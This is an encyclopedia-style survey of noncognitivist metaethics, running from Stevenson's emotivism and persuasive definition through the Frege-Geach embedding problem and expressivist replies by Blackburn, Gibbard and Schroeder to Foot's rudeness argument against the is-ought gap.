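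Stevenson thought that "good" has no exact definition, but as a first approximation he offered "we like this", said in order to make it true. A mother who tells her children "we all like to be neat" knows that they do not, but hopes that hearing it will help them start to like it. A plain order to like neatness would not work, because nobody can come to like something just by trying.

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

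If A wants to go to the cinema one evening and B wants to hear a symphony, they disagree in an ordinary sense of the word, even though neither believes anything false or is describing a state of mind. Stevenson calls this "disagreement in interest" in 1937 and "disagreement in attitude" in later work. It occurs when one person favours something, another opposes it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. The two attitudes cannot both be satisfied, whereas in a disagreement in belief the two beliefs cannot both be true.

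In *Facts and Values*, a collection of his essays, Stevenson (1963) warns against confusing a clash of attitudes with a disagreement about attitudes. If two people dispute whether most voters will favour a tax, they disagree in belief, although their subject is what the voters want. Subjectivists had treated all moral disagreement this way. Stevenson thinks that moral opponents may also hold conflicting beliefs, but that a clash between their own attitudes typically divides them.

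Stevenson's definition of disagreement in attitude gives emotivists the reply to Moore that Ayer lacked. The man who praises thrift and the man who condemns it do disagree, because one is for it and the other is against it. So do the two people who know all about the life of Hume's hermit and still differ over him. However, Stevenson's condition that neither side is content to leave the other alone seems mistaken. It does exclude people who merely prefer different drinks, but it also excludes some real moral disagreements. We disagree with Aristotle about slavery, though we cannot influence him and he never tried to influence us.

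People in such disputes offer facts as reasons. A tells B that Greta Garbo is on at the Bijou, and B answers that Toscanini is conducting an all-Beethoven programme. Each hopes the news will change what the other wants. Neither fact proves a proposal like "let's go to the cinema" or makes it probable, just as "we'll catch cold" is not evidence for "close the door". Stevenson thinks reasons support moral judgments in the same way.

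### Two patterns of analysis

In *Ethics and Language* (1944) Stevenson offered two patterns for analysing moral sentences. In the first, "this is good" means "I approve of this; do so as well". As the encyclopedia article *Stevenson, Charles L. (1908–1979)* explains, "I approve of this" alone would leave out the clash of attitudes. The imperative restores it. It also avoids the problem that Nero posed for Carnap's early theory, since a person who condemns the murder of Nero's mother is asking her hearers to condemn it, not ordering Nero to do anything.

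The other half of the first pattern caused more difficulty, because under it the speaker reports her own state of mind. In a 1950 paper, Stevenson considers a man who is torn over whether to approve of something. The man has to settle the conflict, whereas if "good" merely named his attitude, he would only have to observe himself accurately. When he finally says "it is good", his words express the attitude he has reached. Allan records that Stevenson withdrew the first pattern in 1963.

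According to the second pattern, "this is good" means "this has qualities X, Y, Z", and "good" also praises whatever it describes. A woman who calls her doctor good may mean that he is careful, honest and up to date, and she also recommends him. Another speaker may mean other qualities, and Stevenson thinks that ordinary language does not determine which list is correct.

### Persuasive definition

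Since a word can keep its emotive force while its descriptive meaning changes, people can influence one another by redefining words. Stevenson called this persuasive definition in a 1938 paper. His main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first means only "widely read and acquainted with the arts". People admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment, and loose use makes its meaning vague. A man who cares more about imagination than reading then announces that the "true meaning" of culture is imaginative sensitivity. If people accept his definition, they will come to admire imaginative sensitivity as well.

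Words like "true" and "real" are often a sign of such definitions. When nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was not a poet, they were using a narrow sense of "poet" to lower his reputation. Stevenson finds the same device throughout philosophy. He writes of "justice" that "to choose a meaning is to take sides in a social struggle." Plato defines justice as each class doing its own work, and so gives an aristocracy an honoured name. Jeremy Bentham defines a just law by its contribution to the general happiness, counting the poor man's happiness equally with the rich man's, and so helps democracy.

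Stevenson applies this to the positivists as well. He says their claim that metaphysics has no meaning is correct in their sense of "meaning", just as the critics' claim that Pope was not a poet was correct in their sense of "poet". He allows that both groups drew attention to real differences. The positivists noticed that science and metaphysics use sentences differently, then used the word "nonsense" to discredit metaphysics. Ayer's conclusion that moral judgments lack literal significance is open to the same suspicion. Stevenson's own theory avoids it, because he allows that moral words have meaning and tries to say what kind.

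Stevenson did not think persuasion is always bad, or that persuasive definitions are arbitrary. To decide whether Pope is a poet, one has to read Pope and find out what one values in poetry. Stevenson objected that philosophers had presented such definitions as pure analysis, then looked for proofs where none are possible.

### A dispute about wages

In an essay he wrote in 1941, Stevenson's main example of a moral argument is a dispute about pay. A union says it is only right that a company pay its workers more, and the company's representative says they should get no more than they do now. Suppose the union wants ten per cent.

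They start with the facts. The representative says the increase would ruin the firm, but the accounts show it would take a third of the profits. He also thinks the cost of living has hardly changed, but the price figures show it has gone up by eight per cent. Ordinary inquiry can settle both points. Whether it also settles the dispute depends on what the representative cares about. If he opposed the increase only because he feared bankruptcy, he will now accept it. If he mainly wants to protect the dividend, he can accept all the figures and still refuse.

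Stevenson thinks that the clash of attitudes determines which facts are relevant to the argument and when the argument is over. The company may point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, and the union will reply that this is true but beside the point, since it will not change anyone's attitude to the present wage. If the company comes to favour the increase, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living, even if the two sides still disagree about it.

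Now suppose the company and the union agree on all the facts they have discussed. The present wage is what workers would get in a perfectly competitive market, and a family cannot live on it. The company defines a fair wage as the competitive one, and the union defines it as one that a family can live on. The company's claim that the present wage is fair and the union's claim that it is unfair are then both true, each by its own definition. Neither side can refute the other by pointing to the wage, the market or the price of bread. They still disagree because each is using "fair" to win support for a different policy.

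More facts may still help. The union might show that competitive wages have led parents to take their children out of school to earn money, and the representative might dislike this so much that he gives up his definition. Or the company might show that several neighbouring firms closed after granting a living wage. If no such fact changes anyone's mind, the parties can appeal to each other's sympathy or agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. If that fails too, the workers can strike.

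Science could settle every dispute of this kind only if people who shared all their beliefs would always come to share their attitudes. Stevenson thinks this assumption is useful because it keeps people looking for facts, but he sees no evidence that it is true. Like Carnap with his two perfect reasoners, he claims only that a difference could remain, and he does not say how often one does. Moore could again answer that one side has a false belief, this time about fairness. Stevenson replies that we can explain everything the two sides do without assuming such a belief, and that non-natural qualities look like "the invisible shadows cast by emotive meaning". This is a good reason to prefer his theory if it explains moral argument as well as Moore's does, but his critics denied that it does.

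### Causes and reasons

Critics often complained that emotivism leaves no room for thought. Stevenson answered in the 1950 paper that it leaves more room than other theories. A man who cannot decide about a plan will look into its consequences. If he learns that it leads to something he values, he will favour it more, and he may learn this from any of the sciences. If "good" instead meant "helps society to survive", only facts about survival would count. Suppose the plan would produce a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, secure but without poetry. Most of us would want to consider that loss, but under this definition it would be irrelevant. Stevenson's analysis does not limit in advance the facts that a person may consider.

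The American philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1959 that this account of reasons is too broad. According to the encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, Stevenson counted as a reason any factual consideration that might influence someone's attitude in the right direction. Suppose the company's representative softens when he hears that the union's leader went to his old school. The news has changed his attitude, but it has no bearing on whether the wage is fair.

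Stevenson replied that we can call such a consideration irrelevant, and that doing so is a further moral judgment, which expresses disapproval of letting the consideration influence us. On this view, psychologists can discover which facts will change a person's mind, but they cannot tell her which facts ought to. The reply is consistent, and Brandt's own judgments of relevance are presumably moral judgments too. But Brandt wanted a standard of relevance that is independent of everybody's attitudes, and the reply doesn't provide one. In 1962 Stevenson admitted that his earlier work on justifying reasons had been "seriously misleading".

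R. M. Hare, an English noncognitivist, thought that Stevenson had confused moral argument with propaganda. Alasdair MacIntyre similarly argued in *After Virtue* that if emotivism is true, there is no real difference between manipulating people and treating them as rational beings, because every moral speaker is only trying to bring other people's attitudes into line with his own.

Stevenson distinguishes two ways to influence a hearer's attitudes. A speaker can give facts or rely on the emotional force of words. In the 1937 paper he imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one who agree on all the consequences of a public dole for the poor but disagree about whether it would be good. The sympathetic man may describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other begins to feel for them. Stevenson sees no reason to scorn this, since he thinks people's characters grow through such contact.

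His distinction does not quite match the one MacIntyre had in mind. A liar manipulates his victim by changing her beliefs, while the sympathetic man may be entirely open about appealing to emotion. But emotivists can describe manipulation in other terms. They might say that a speaker manipulates someone if his influence would fail once she understood what he was doing. This description is factual, so emotivists can use it, but they cannot claim that manipulation is wrong independently of all attitudes. MacIntyre's charge that the difference between manipulation and other influence disappears is therefore too strong, though he is right that, on this theory, only our attitudes give the difference its moral importance.

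### Calm judgments

People often make moral judgments without any noticeable emotion. A tax inspector checking her hundredth return of the week may think that fraud is wrong and feel only tired. If her judgment expresses an emotion, it is hard to say which one.

The objection counts against the simplest version of emotivism, in which every moral judgment expresses a momentary feeling. Stevenson's theory does not require such a feeling, because he treats an attitude as a disposition, so a man can love his brother while asleep. The inspector is against fraud if she would be indignant to find that a friend had committed it, ashamed to commit it herself, and willing to take some trouble to stop it. Allan develops this idea by distinguishing low-level wants from our most lasting and reflective attitudes, and assigns moral judgments to the latter. This is close to Carnap's "satisfaction in the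 long run", and it explains how we can judge that we should not do what we badly want to do.

It does not help with Qu's sociopath, who calls murder wrong but does not mind it at all. Emotivists usually say that he is only repeating what other people call wrong. *Emotive Theory of Ethics* points out that they need a reason for this claim that does not already assume emotivism.

The reply also requires emotivists to say which dispositions are moral, since people have lasting attitudes to football teams too. Stevenson identifies moral dispositions by the guilt, indignation and shock that accompany them, and adds that we are proud to find we have them. Some critics object that guilt already involves the thought that one has done wrong, and that moral approval is simply the attitude of judging a thing good. If so, emotivists are explaining moral judgment in terms of itself. Stevenson doubts that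 the distinction between moral and other attitudes matters much, so the problem worries him less than it might. He imagines a monk whose conscience wholly favours chastity but who regularly acts on his other desires. Stevenson suspects that we would be more interested in the monk's preferences than in his moral code, because his preferences determine what he does.

### The whale and the rabbit

Blanshard imagines a ship that strikes a whale during the night. The whale dies after a long struggle, and a passenger who learns of this in the morning says that its suffering was a very bad thing. Blanshard argues that, if emotivism is true, nothing bad happened during the night. On that view, the only badness began with the passenger's feeling several hours later, and there would have been none if she had stayed in bed. He objects that pain is bad when and where it occurs.

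He then reverses the example. Suppose the ship's mate had made the story up and there was no whale. The passenger has the same feeling and makes the same remark, so if emotivism is right, the case must be just as bad as before. But when she learns the truth, she is relieved and says that nothing bad happened after all.

Blanshard used the example of a rabbit caught in a trap when he first made this argument, and Paul Edwards answered it in *The Logic of Moral Discourse* (1955). According to Edwards, Blanshard confuses two claims. Emotivists hold that someone who calls a thing bad expresses an attitude against it, not that her attitude creates a quality of badness that exists only while she disapproves.

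Edwards is right about this. The passenger has her attitude in the morning, but it is directed at the suffering in the night. She is also against suffering that nobody discovers. When she says that the whale's pain would have been bad even if no one had known, she expresses that attitude and makes no claim about the powers of her own mind. The same reply answers Blanshard's story of a manservant who secretly poisons his rich master and feels only pleased with himself. Blanshard thinks an emotivist must find no wrong in the murder, since nobody in the story disapproves of it. But an emotivist who hears the story can disapprove of the murder and say so.

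Blanshard replies that the emotivist is changing the subject. Ordinary people want to know whether the pain really was bad, whatever anyone feels about it, and the emotivist has to say that there is no such fact. Edwards tries to answer this by adding a description to the attitude, much as in Stevenson's second pattern. He says the remark about the rabbit states that it suffered intense, prolonged and pointless pain, and also expresses a feeling about it. The statement is true of the past, and would be false if nobody had set a trap. Blanshard answers that words like "agony" already contain a judgment of value. If we say only that the animal had a sensation of a certain intensity from ten in the morning until seven in the evening, we leave out what we meant by calling it terrible.

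We have left something out, but Edwards can say that what we left out is our attitude, so this test does not decide between him and Blanshard. Blanshard has better evidence in the way people talk. They say it is true that the pain was bad, and they regard anyone who denies it as mistaken. Hägerström could have accepted this evidence without believing in badness, by treating the passenger's calm remark as a secondary valuation, which falsely ascribes a property to the pain. Ayer and Stevenson did not treat it that way, so they must explain what the passenger means when she says "if nothing bad happened, I was mistaken", since in the first half of that sentence she uses "bad" without condemning anything.

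## How moral sentences can enter into logic, since 1952

People draw conclusions from moral sentences as easily as from any others. Someone who thinks that stealing is wrong, and that taking this bicycle would be stealing, has to conclude that taking it would be wrong. Emotivists have trouble explaining why, because they treat a moral sentence as a cry of disapproval, which cannot serve as a premise. R. M. Hare tried to give noncognitivism a logic in *The Language of Morals* (1952).

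### Hare's universal prescriptions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen had described the difficulty in the 1930s. "Keep this promise" seems to follow from "keep your promises" and "this is a promise of yours". But logicians usually call an argument valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and a command is neither true nor false.

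Hare answered by dividing sentences into two parts. "You will take an umbrella" and "take an umbrella" describe the same thing, your taking an umbrella, and Hare called this shared description the phrastic. The other part, the neustic, shows whether the speaker is predicting that you will do it or telling you to. He hoped that logic could work almost entirely on the phrastic. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "it is raining" would then yield "take an umbrella", for the same reason that the matching predictions yield "you will take an umbrella". Hare added a rule that no command follows from premises that contain no command. Since he thought that moral judgments prescribe, he concluded that they cannot follow from purely factual premises either, which is the is-ought gap.

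Moral prescriptions differ from ordinary commands because they are universal. An officer can order one soldier to dig and let another rest for no reason. But if a landlord says that a tenant ought to leave because he is a month behind with the rent, on Hare's view the landlord prescribes the same for every tenant in that position, including himself if he is ever in it. If the landlord cannot accept this, he must withdraw the judgment or find a relevant difference between the cases.

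Hare could therefore explain supervenience, the principle that two acts cannot differ only in that one is right and the other wrong. For Moore it was a puzzling connection between goodness and other properties, but for Hare it was only a demand for consistency in what people prescribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this explanation depends on the judgments being universal, not on their being prescriptions, so a cognitivist can often explain supervenience just as well. Consistency alone also cannot settle moral disputes. A landlord who sincerely wants every late payer evicted, himself included, makes no logical mistake, and Hare called such people fanatics.

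Hare also complained that Stevenson had mistaken the effects of moral talk for its meaning. "Shut the door" means the same whether the hearer obeys, refuses or laughs, and logic applies to what the speaker said, not to its effects. To show that moral words guide choice, Hare imagined missionaries meeting cannibals who have a word for commending things, but who commend quite different things from the missionaries. He thought we would still translate the word as "good". This is persuasive, but it shows only that members of a community normally act on their moral judgments, not that everyone who makes a moral judgment is moved by it.

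Commands also differ from moral sentences in that only moral sentences can follow "if", a difference that Hare's umbrella example hides. A command can be the main clause of a conditional, but "if take an umbrella, you will stay dry" is ungrammatical.

### Tormenting the cat

The English philosopher Peter Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, made this into an objection to a family of theories. His main target was a group of Oxford philosophers who held that to call an act voluntary is to hold someone responsible for it, not to describe it. Geach thought such theories were too easy to invent, and made one up in which calling a man happy "macarizes" him, as the Beatitudes do, rather than describing him. Theories like this explain what we do when we call a thing bad, but they don't account for sentences that use the word "bad" without calling anything bad. For example, someone who says "if gambling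 is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad" condemns neither gambling nor inviting people to gamble.

John Searle raised a similar objection in 1962. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, gave the argument that philosophers still use as the test case. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Tormenting the cat is bad.
2. If tormenting the cat is bad, then so is getting your little brother to do it.
3. Therefore getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

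This argument is plainly valid. But suppose that "tormenting the cat is bad" means only "boo to tormenting the cat!" A speaker boos when she asserts line 1, but she need not boo when she asserts line 2, which even a boy who enjoys tormenting the cat can accept. So the words "tormenting the cat is bad" must mean something else after "if", or nothing at all. If they mean something else, the argument fails in the same way as this one: if Tom is at the bank, his feet are wet; Tom is at the bank, cashing a cheque; so his feet are wet.

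Geach took from the German logician Gottlob Frege the view that a thought has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. A cognitivist can therefore say that the same words express the same thought in both premises, and that the speaker asserts it only in line 1. The difficulty for noncognitivists is called the embedding problem or the Frege-Geach problem.

Geach thought it "hopeless" to explain the word "bad" by the act of condemning. Hare replied in 1970 that Geach had dismissed the idea too quickly. "Grass is not green" is true in different circumstances from "grass is green", yet nobody thinks that "green" has changed its meaning. We understand the longer sentence because we know how "not" changes the shorter one. Noncognitivists need similar rules for "not", "or" and "if", so that we can work out what attitude a complex sentence expresses from the attitudes that go with its parts.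 Hare was right that Geach had not shown such rules to be impossible, but Hare did not work them out himself. Philosophers who try to work them out, and who take the meaning of a sentence to be the state of mind it expresses, are expressivists in the strict sense.

### Blackburn's attitudes towards attitudes

Simon Blackburn proposed a rule for "if" in *Spreading the Word* (1984) as part of a project he calls quasi-realism, which starts from attitudes alone and tries to justify talking about ethics as realists do. On his account, a woman who asserts line 2 expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. She approves of making one disapproval "follow upon" another, so that a person who disapproves of tormenting the cat also disapproves of getting his brother to torment it.

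Now suppose that she accepts both premises but does not mind people getting their little brothers to torment the cat. She disapproves of tormenting the cat, and she approves of letting that disapproval lead to disapproval of getting a little brother to do it, but she lacks the second disapproval. Blackburn says that she has "a fractured sensibility".

The American philosopher Mark Schroeder, in *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions* (2011), thinks the clash is clearer if line 2 expresses disapproval. The speaker might approve of two rival combinations of attitudes, as one can approve of two rival candidates. But if she disapproves of being against tormenting the cat without being against getting one's brother to do it, she is in the state she disapproves of.

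G. F. Schueler and Bob Hale objected that this is a moral failing, not a logical one. On this theory, disapproving of something means thinking it wrong, so the woman is merely doing what she thinks is wrong. Similarly, a man who thinks he ought to write to his mother but never does is not contradicting himself.

In 1996 Mark van Roojen showed that the difficulty is more than a matter of labels. If line 2 expresses disapproval of holding one attitude without the other, it means the same as "It is wrong to disapprove of tormenting the cat without disapproving of getting your brother to do it." The two sentences should then support the same conclusions, but they do not. Holding one attitude without the other might be wrong only because it would upset your mother, and then it would not follow that getting your brother to torment the cat is bad.

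Schroeder long believed that this was fatal to Blackburn's approach, but he later found a solution. On his new account, "if" expresses a different attitude, which he calls disagreement, and so do "not" and "false". Line 2 then means the same as "it is false that tormenting the cat is bad and getting your brother to do it is not". This is harmless because the two sentences support the same conclusions, at least on the reading of "if" that logicians normally use. The solution answers van Roojen, but somebody still has to prove that states of disagreement conflict in all the cases where logic requires it.

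### Gibbard's worlds and norms

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard began from the contents of judgments. Philosophers often represent the content of a factual sentence as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which it is true. Gibbard pairs worlds with complete systems of norms, each of which classifies every act as forbidden, permitted or required on the basis of its natural features. Judging that the cat is asleep rules out every pair in whose world the cat is awake, and judging an act forbidden rules out every pair whose norms allow it, given the facts of the pair's world. The content of a judgment is the set of pairs that remain.

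To apply this to the cat, hold the facts fixed and read "bad" as "forbidden". (Gibbard's own account of moral wrongness takes another step. Roughly, he calls an act wrong if guilt in the agent and resentment in other people would be rational, and "rational" is the word that expresses acceptance of norms.) Four kinds of norms are then possible:

| Norms | Tormenting the cat | Getting your brother to do it | Line 1 leaves them in? | Line 2 leaves them in? | Line 3 leaves them in? |
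|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden | Forbidden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Forbidden | Allowed | Yes | No | No |
| C | Allowed | Forbidden | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Allowed | Allowed | No | Yes | No |

Line 1 has the content {A, B}. A conditional leaves in whatever makes its "if" clause fail or its main clause hold, so line 2 has the content {C, D} ∪ {A, C} = {A, C, D}. Only A is in both sets, and it is also in {A, C}, the content of line 3. For Gibbard, an argument is valid when its conclusion leaves in everything that the premises jointly leave in, so this one is valid. The words "tormenting the cat is bad" contribute the same set in lines 1 and 2, so there is no equivocation.

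The method also works for sentences that mix facts and values. "If the cat feels pain, tormenting it is bad" rules out exactly the pairs in which the cat feels pain and the norms allow tormenting it.

But these sets are not distinctively noncognitivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* explains, following James Dreier, that a realist could use the same pairs to represent her beliefs about which natural features make acts wrong. Gibbard therefore needs a separate argument that ruling out a norm means taking a practical attitude rather than forming a belief. The sets show which moral judgments conflict without explaining why the attitudes conflict.

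In *Thinking How to Live* (2003) Gibbard replaced norms with plans, which can conflict, since nobody can carry out a plan to stay at home and a plan to go out at the same time. He argued that creatures who make plans for many possible situations would need a language much like our language of "ought". They would also need plans for other people's situations. On this view, when I judge that Nero ought not to have killed his mother, I am planning what to do if I am ever in exactly Nero's place. This answers the objection that no one can command Nero, but some philosophers doubt that anyone makes such plans.

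### Three places for "not"

"Not" looks simpler than "if", but it turned out to be harder for expressivists. Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999 that the sentence "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong" has three places for "not", whereas "Jon disapproves of murdering", which should have the same meaning, has only two:

| What "not" applies to | In terms of wrongness | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|---|
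| Jon's thinking | Jon does not think that murdering is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of murdering |
| "Wrong" | Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong | No such place |
| "Murdering" | Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong | Jon disapproves of not murdering |

The three sentences in the middle column have different meanings. In the top row Jon may have no opinion about murdering, in the second he thinks that it is permissible, and in the last he thinks that it is required. Expressivists have no phrase for the attitude in the second row.

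Expressivists could say that "murdering is not wrong" expresses tolerance of murdering, but then they would have to explain why a person cannot consistently both tolerate murdering and disapprove of it. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, imagines a woman who says that being permissible and being impermissible are two separate, unanalysable properties, and that nothing can have both. We would want her to explain why nothing can have both.

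Geach had already noticed the difference between belief and feeling that causes the problem. Christians and Muslims call each other unbelievers, he wrote, but each group believes the opposite of what the other believes, rather than engaging in a special activity of unbelieving. Love and hate, however, are opposite attitudes towards the same thing. Beliefs conflict when their contents do, and ordinary logic explains why the contents conflict, but nothing comparable explains why disapproval and tolerance should conflict.

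Expressivists have tried to do without such an explanation. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons assign a new type of attitude to each type of complex sentence and treat the conflicts between these attitudes as basic. Since sentences can grow without limit, their account needs infinitely many unexplained conflicts. Gibbard's 2003 version has a different problem. His imaginary perfect planners always decide either to do a thing or not to do it, so they never regard an act as merely permissible, and "murdering is not wrong" ends up meaning the same as "not murdering is wrong". Dreier's remedy is to let the planners be indifferent between two options, which is different from being undecided. Schroeder accepts that this separates the two sentences but says that it still assumes the conflict between disapproval and tolerance without explaining it.

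### Being for

Schroeder's own solution is to ask why "grass is green" causes no such problem. If "green" expressed a single attitude, believing-green, we would not know how to negate it either. But to believe-green something is to have a general attitude, belief, with the property of being green as part of its content, and "not" can go between the two. Disapproval, he proposes, has the same structure. It consists of a general practical attitude that he calls "being for", directed at blaming people for something. To think murdering wrong is to be for blaming people for murdering. This gives three places for "not":

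- Jon is not for blaming people for murdering.
- Jon is for not blaming people for murdering.
- Jon is for blaming people for not murdering.

The missing attitude is in the middle. It conflicts with disapproval because nobody can both blame and not blame a person for the same murder. Schroeder has to assume that being for inconsistent things is inconsistent. The same is true of intentions, which are also practical, but not of every attitude, since we can consistently wonder whether it will rain and also wonder whether it will not.

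This account explains why the argument about the cat is valid. Line 1 expresses being for blaming people who torment the cat. Schroeder reads line 2 as "either tormenting the cat is not bad or getting your brother to do it is bad", so it expresses being for either not blaming the tormentors or blaming those who get their brothers to do it. Someone who accepts both lines but denies line 3 is for blaming the tormentors, for either not blaming them or blaming the instigators, and for not blaming the instigators. No one could do all three things this person is for, because they are logically inconsistent.

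If blaming someone involves thinking that he did wrong, the account is circular, much like the attempt to define moral attitudes by guilt. Schroeder can escape the circle, because he offers blaming only as an example and says that avoiding would do as well. Mixed sentences are a more serious problem for him. "Murdering is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "murdering is not wrong" and "grass is not green". To explain both conflicts in the same way, he has to say that all three sentences express the same type of attitude, so "grass is green" must also express a state of being for something.

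Schroeder suggests that to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green. This creates a new difficulty with "not", because a person who is for not proceeding as if grass is green may be unsure about its colour rather than believe that it is not green. He therefore treats each belief as a pair of states. Someone who believes that grass is green is both for proceeding as if it is green and for not proceeding as if it is not green. Someone who believes that grass is not green is both for proceeding as if it is not green and for not proceeding as if it is green.

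Noncognitivists had usually argued that moral judgments move us to act and beliefs do not. If Schroeder is right, their most promising defense requires them to explain belief itself as a practical attitude. *Synopsis of Being For* (Schroeder, 2009) describes further problems. His method gives factual sentences the right truth conditions if they contain only simple connectives and words like "all" and "some", but he argues that it cannot do so for sentences with tense, words like "might", or "most". He concludes that expressivism is coherent but "an extremely unpromising hypothesis about the language that we actually speak".

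Other philosophers have tried to avoid these costs:

- Horgan and Timmons continue to defend unexplained conflicts between attitudes.
- *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* agrees with Schroeder that disapproval needs more structure, but supplies it with a quantifier, a term like "all" or "some", and does without an activity such as blaming.
- Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder, who won a prize for their solution, as the University of Amsterdam (2019) announced, explain the meanings of words by rules of inference. From "murdering is wrong" we may infer disapproval of murdering, and the reverse. Their rule for "not" depends on the difference between asserting a sentence and rejecting it, and it applies to moral and factual sentences alike.

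The last proposal seems to assume the least, because it takes only the conflict between asserting and rejecting a sentence as basic. *Against Being For* (2022) argues that Schroeder's account of belief fails. Even if it does, that would not make Geach right, because an expressivist needs no account of factual belief to explain why Geach's argument about the cat is valid.

### Evidence and certainty

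We can use logic to find which judgments are inconsistent with each other, but not to decide which of them to give up. This leads to an objection that Cian Dorr raised in 2002. Suppose a woman accepts the sentence "if tormenting the cat is bad, my brother will not do it". At first she has no view about tormenting cats, but then she comes to disapprove of it and concludes that her brother will leave the cat alone. On the expressivist account, she has formed a belief about her brother because her own attitude changed, which looks like wishful thinking.

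Some expressivists reply that a solution to the embedding problem also answers Dorr, because it shows that the woman cannot consistently accept the premises and deny the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Roojen thinks they need more than this, because she could restore consistency just as well by giving up her conditional. To say when she should give it up, expressivists must explain how an attitude like disapproval can fit the evidence well or badly. Cognitivists can say that she has found evidence that tormenting the cat is bad, but they must also explain what such evidence is.

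Michael Smith raised a related difficulty about certainty. Someone may be almost sure that white lies are slightly wrong, and quite unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong. Moral judgments therefore vary in certainty, in importance, and in how easily new information would change them. Desires seem to vary only in strength and stability. If strength corresponds to importance and stability to resistance to new information, desires have no third feature to correspond to certainty, just as the attitude had one feature too few to account for "not".

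### Attitudes with beliefs attached

Stevenson had allowed that "good" may describe a thing as well as praise it. Hybrid theorists use the descriptive part to solve the embedding problem. In one version, due to Stephen Barker and Michael Ridge, the speaker's own attitudes determine what she describes. Suppose she disapproves of whatever causes needless pain. When she calls tormenting the cat bad, she says that it causes needless pain and expresses disapproval of causing it. Her conditional means that if tormenting the cat causes needless pain, so does getting her brother to do it. The argument is then about pain, and it is valid by ordinary logic. For the conclusion's attitude to follow from the premises too, the theorist can say that the speaker expresses this same disapproval whenever she uses "bad", even after "if".

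But attitudes vary. If the woman changes her mind about what she is against halfway through the argument, "bad" changes its meaning and Geach's charge of equivocation applies again. A hearer also cannot tell what she has said about the cat unless he already knows what she disapproves of.

David Copp and Daniel Boisvert avoid this by comparing moral words with slurs, which describe the same group whoever uses them and also express contempt for it. But when someone uses a slur to report another person's opinion, we usually hear the speaker's own contempt, whereas we learn only Sarah's attitude from "Sarah thinks that cursing is wrong". If moral words describe the same property for everyone, we must also ask what that property is, and Moore's open question applies to any answer.

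On either version, moral sentences partly state facts, so hybrid theories give up the claim that value judgments are neither true nor false. That claim may be worth giving up, but then the logic of moral sentences comes from their factual part, and the attitude contributes little to it.

### Minimalism about truth

The thin theory of truth that Carnap came to hold, now called minimalism, allows an expressivist to call moral sentences true. Some philosophers, including Daniel Stoljar and Paul Horwich, have hoped this would solve the whole embedding problem. Logicians explain "if" and "or" by the truth and falsity of the sentences these words join, and the same explanation might cover moral sentences if they can be true in the thin sense.

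Dreier invented a word to show that minimalism is not enough. Suppose that people attract Bob's attention by calling "Hiyo, Bob!", and that they later start to say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, we know when to use it, and we can state rules for reasoning with "if". Yet we have no idea what "if Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means. If minimalism were enough, we would understand it. Expressivists still have to explain what someone thinks when she accepts a conditional about badness, as Blackburn, Gibbard and Schroeder tried to do.

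Minimalism may also remove the contrast between expressivism and realism. Its thin treatment of "true" extends naturally to "fact", "property" and "belief". An expressivist can then say that cruelty has the property of being wrong, that this is a fact, and that she believes it. A realist says the same, so it becomes hard to tell what they disagree about.

Blackburn and a realist may still disagree about how to explain moral judgments. A realist explains the judgment that cruelty is wrong as a representation of cruelty's wrongness. Blackburn explains it by the purpose of moral judgments, which is to guide our desires and choices. He mentions wrongness only when he makes moral judgments himself. This seems a real difference, even though the two now accept the same sentences.

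In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 69 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards cognitivism about moral judgment, and about 21 per cent noncognitivism. In 2009 the figures were about 66 and 17 per cent, but the two surveys covered different groups of philosophers, so the comparison shows little about whether opinion changed. The two labels also don't separate views cleanly. Horgan and Timmons, like Ayer, deny that moral sentences describe the world, but they count moral judgments as beliefs and call their view "nondescriptivist cognitivism".

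## Deriving an ought from an is, since 1958

Ayer, Stevenson and Hare all thought that two people could agree on every fact about an act and still reach opposite moral conclusions, without either reasoning badly. The is-ought gap seemed to guarantee this, because if no value judgment follows from the facts, anyone can accept the facts and reject the judgment. From 1958, several philosophers offered counterexamples to the gap, and logicians tried to state it precisely enough to prove it.

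### Rudeness

The Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, took her example from etiquette. "Rude" is a word of mild condemnation, and people who call something rude will normally avoid doing it. But they cannot apply the word to just anything. On Foot's account, behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, as when a man pushes someone out of his way. Her argument, applied to such a man, is short:

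1. He caused offence by showing a lack of respect.
2. Therefore he was rude.

Foot thinks nobody can accept the premise and deny the conclusion. Suppose someone denies it and, when asked what would be rude, answers "walking slowly up to a front door". He has not discovered a new kind of rudeness; Foot compares him to someone who says he is sitting on a pile of hay and offers as evidence that the thing under him has four wooden legs and a hard back.

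Foot allows that a man can resist the step from facts to a value judgment in one way, by rejecting the whole practice of praising and blaming that goes with words like "polite" and "rude". Arguments with him about rudeness would then "not so much break down as never begin".

This concession weakens her counterexample. The man who rejects the practice agrees that someone gave offence through lack of respect, but he condemns nobody. If "rude" means only "offensive through lack of respect", he has to accept the conclusion, but he condemns nobody by accepting it. If calling behaviour rude also condemns it, he can accept the premise without being committed to the conclusion. Foot is right that he can't say the behaviour was *not* rude, since that would also use the concept, but this doesn't mean he has to accept that it was rude.

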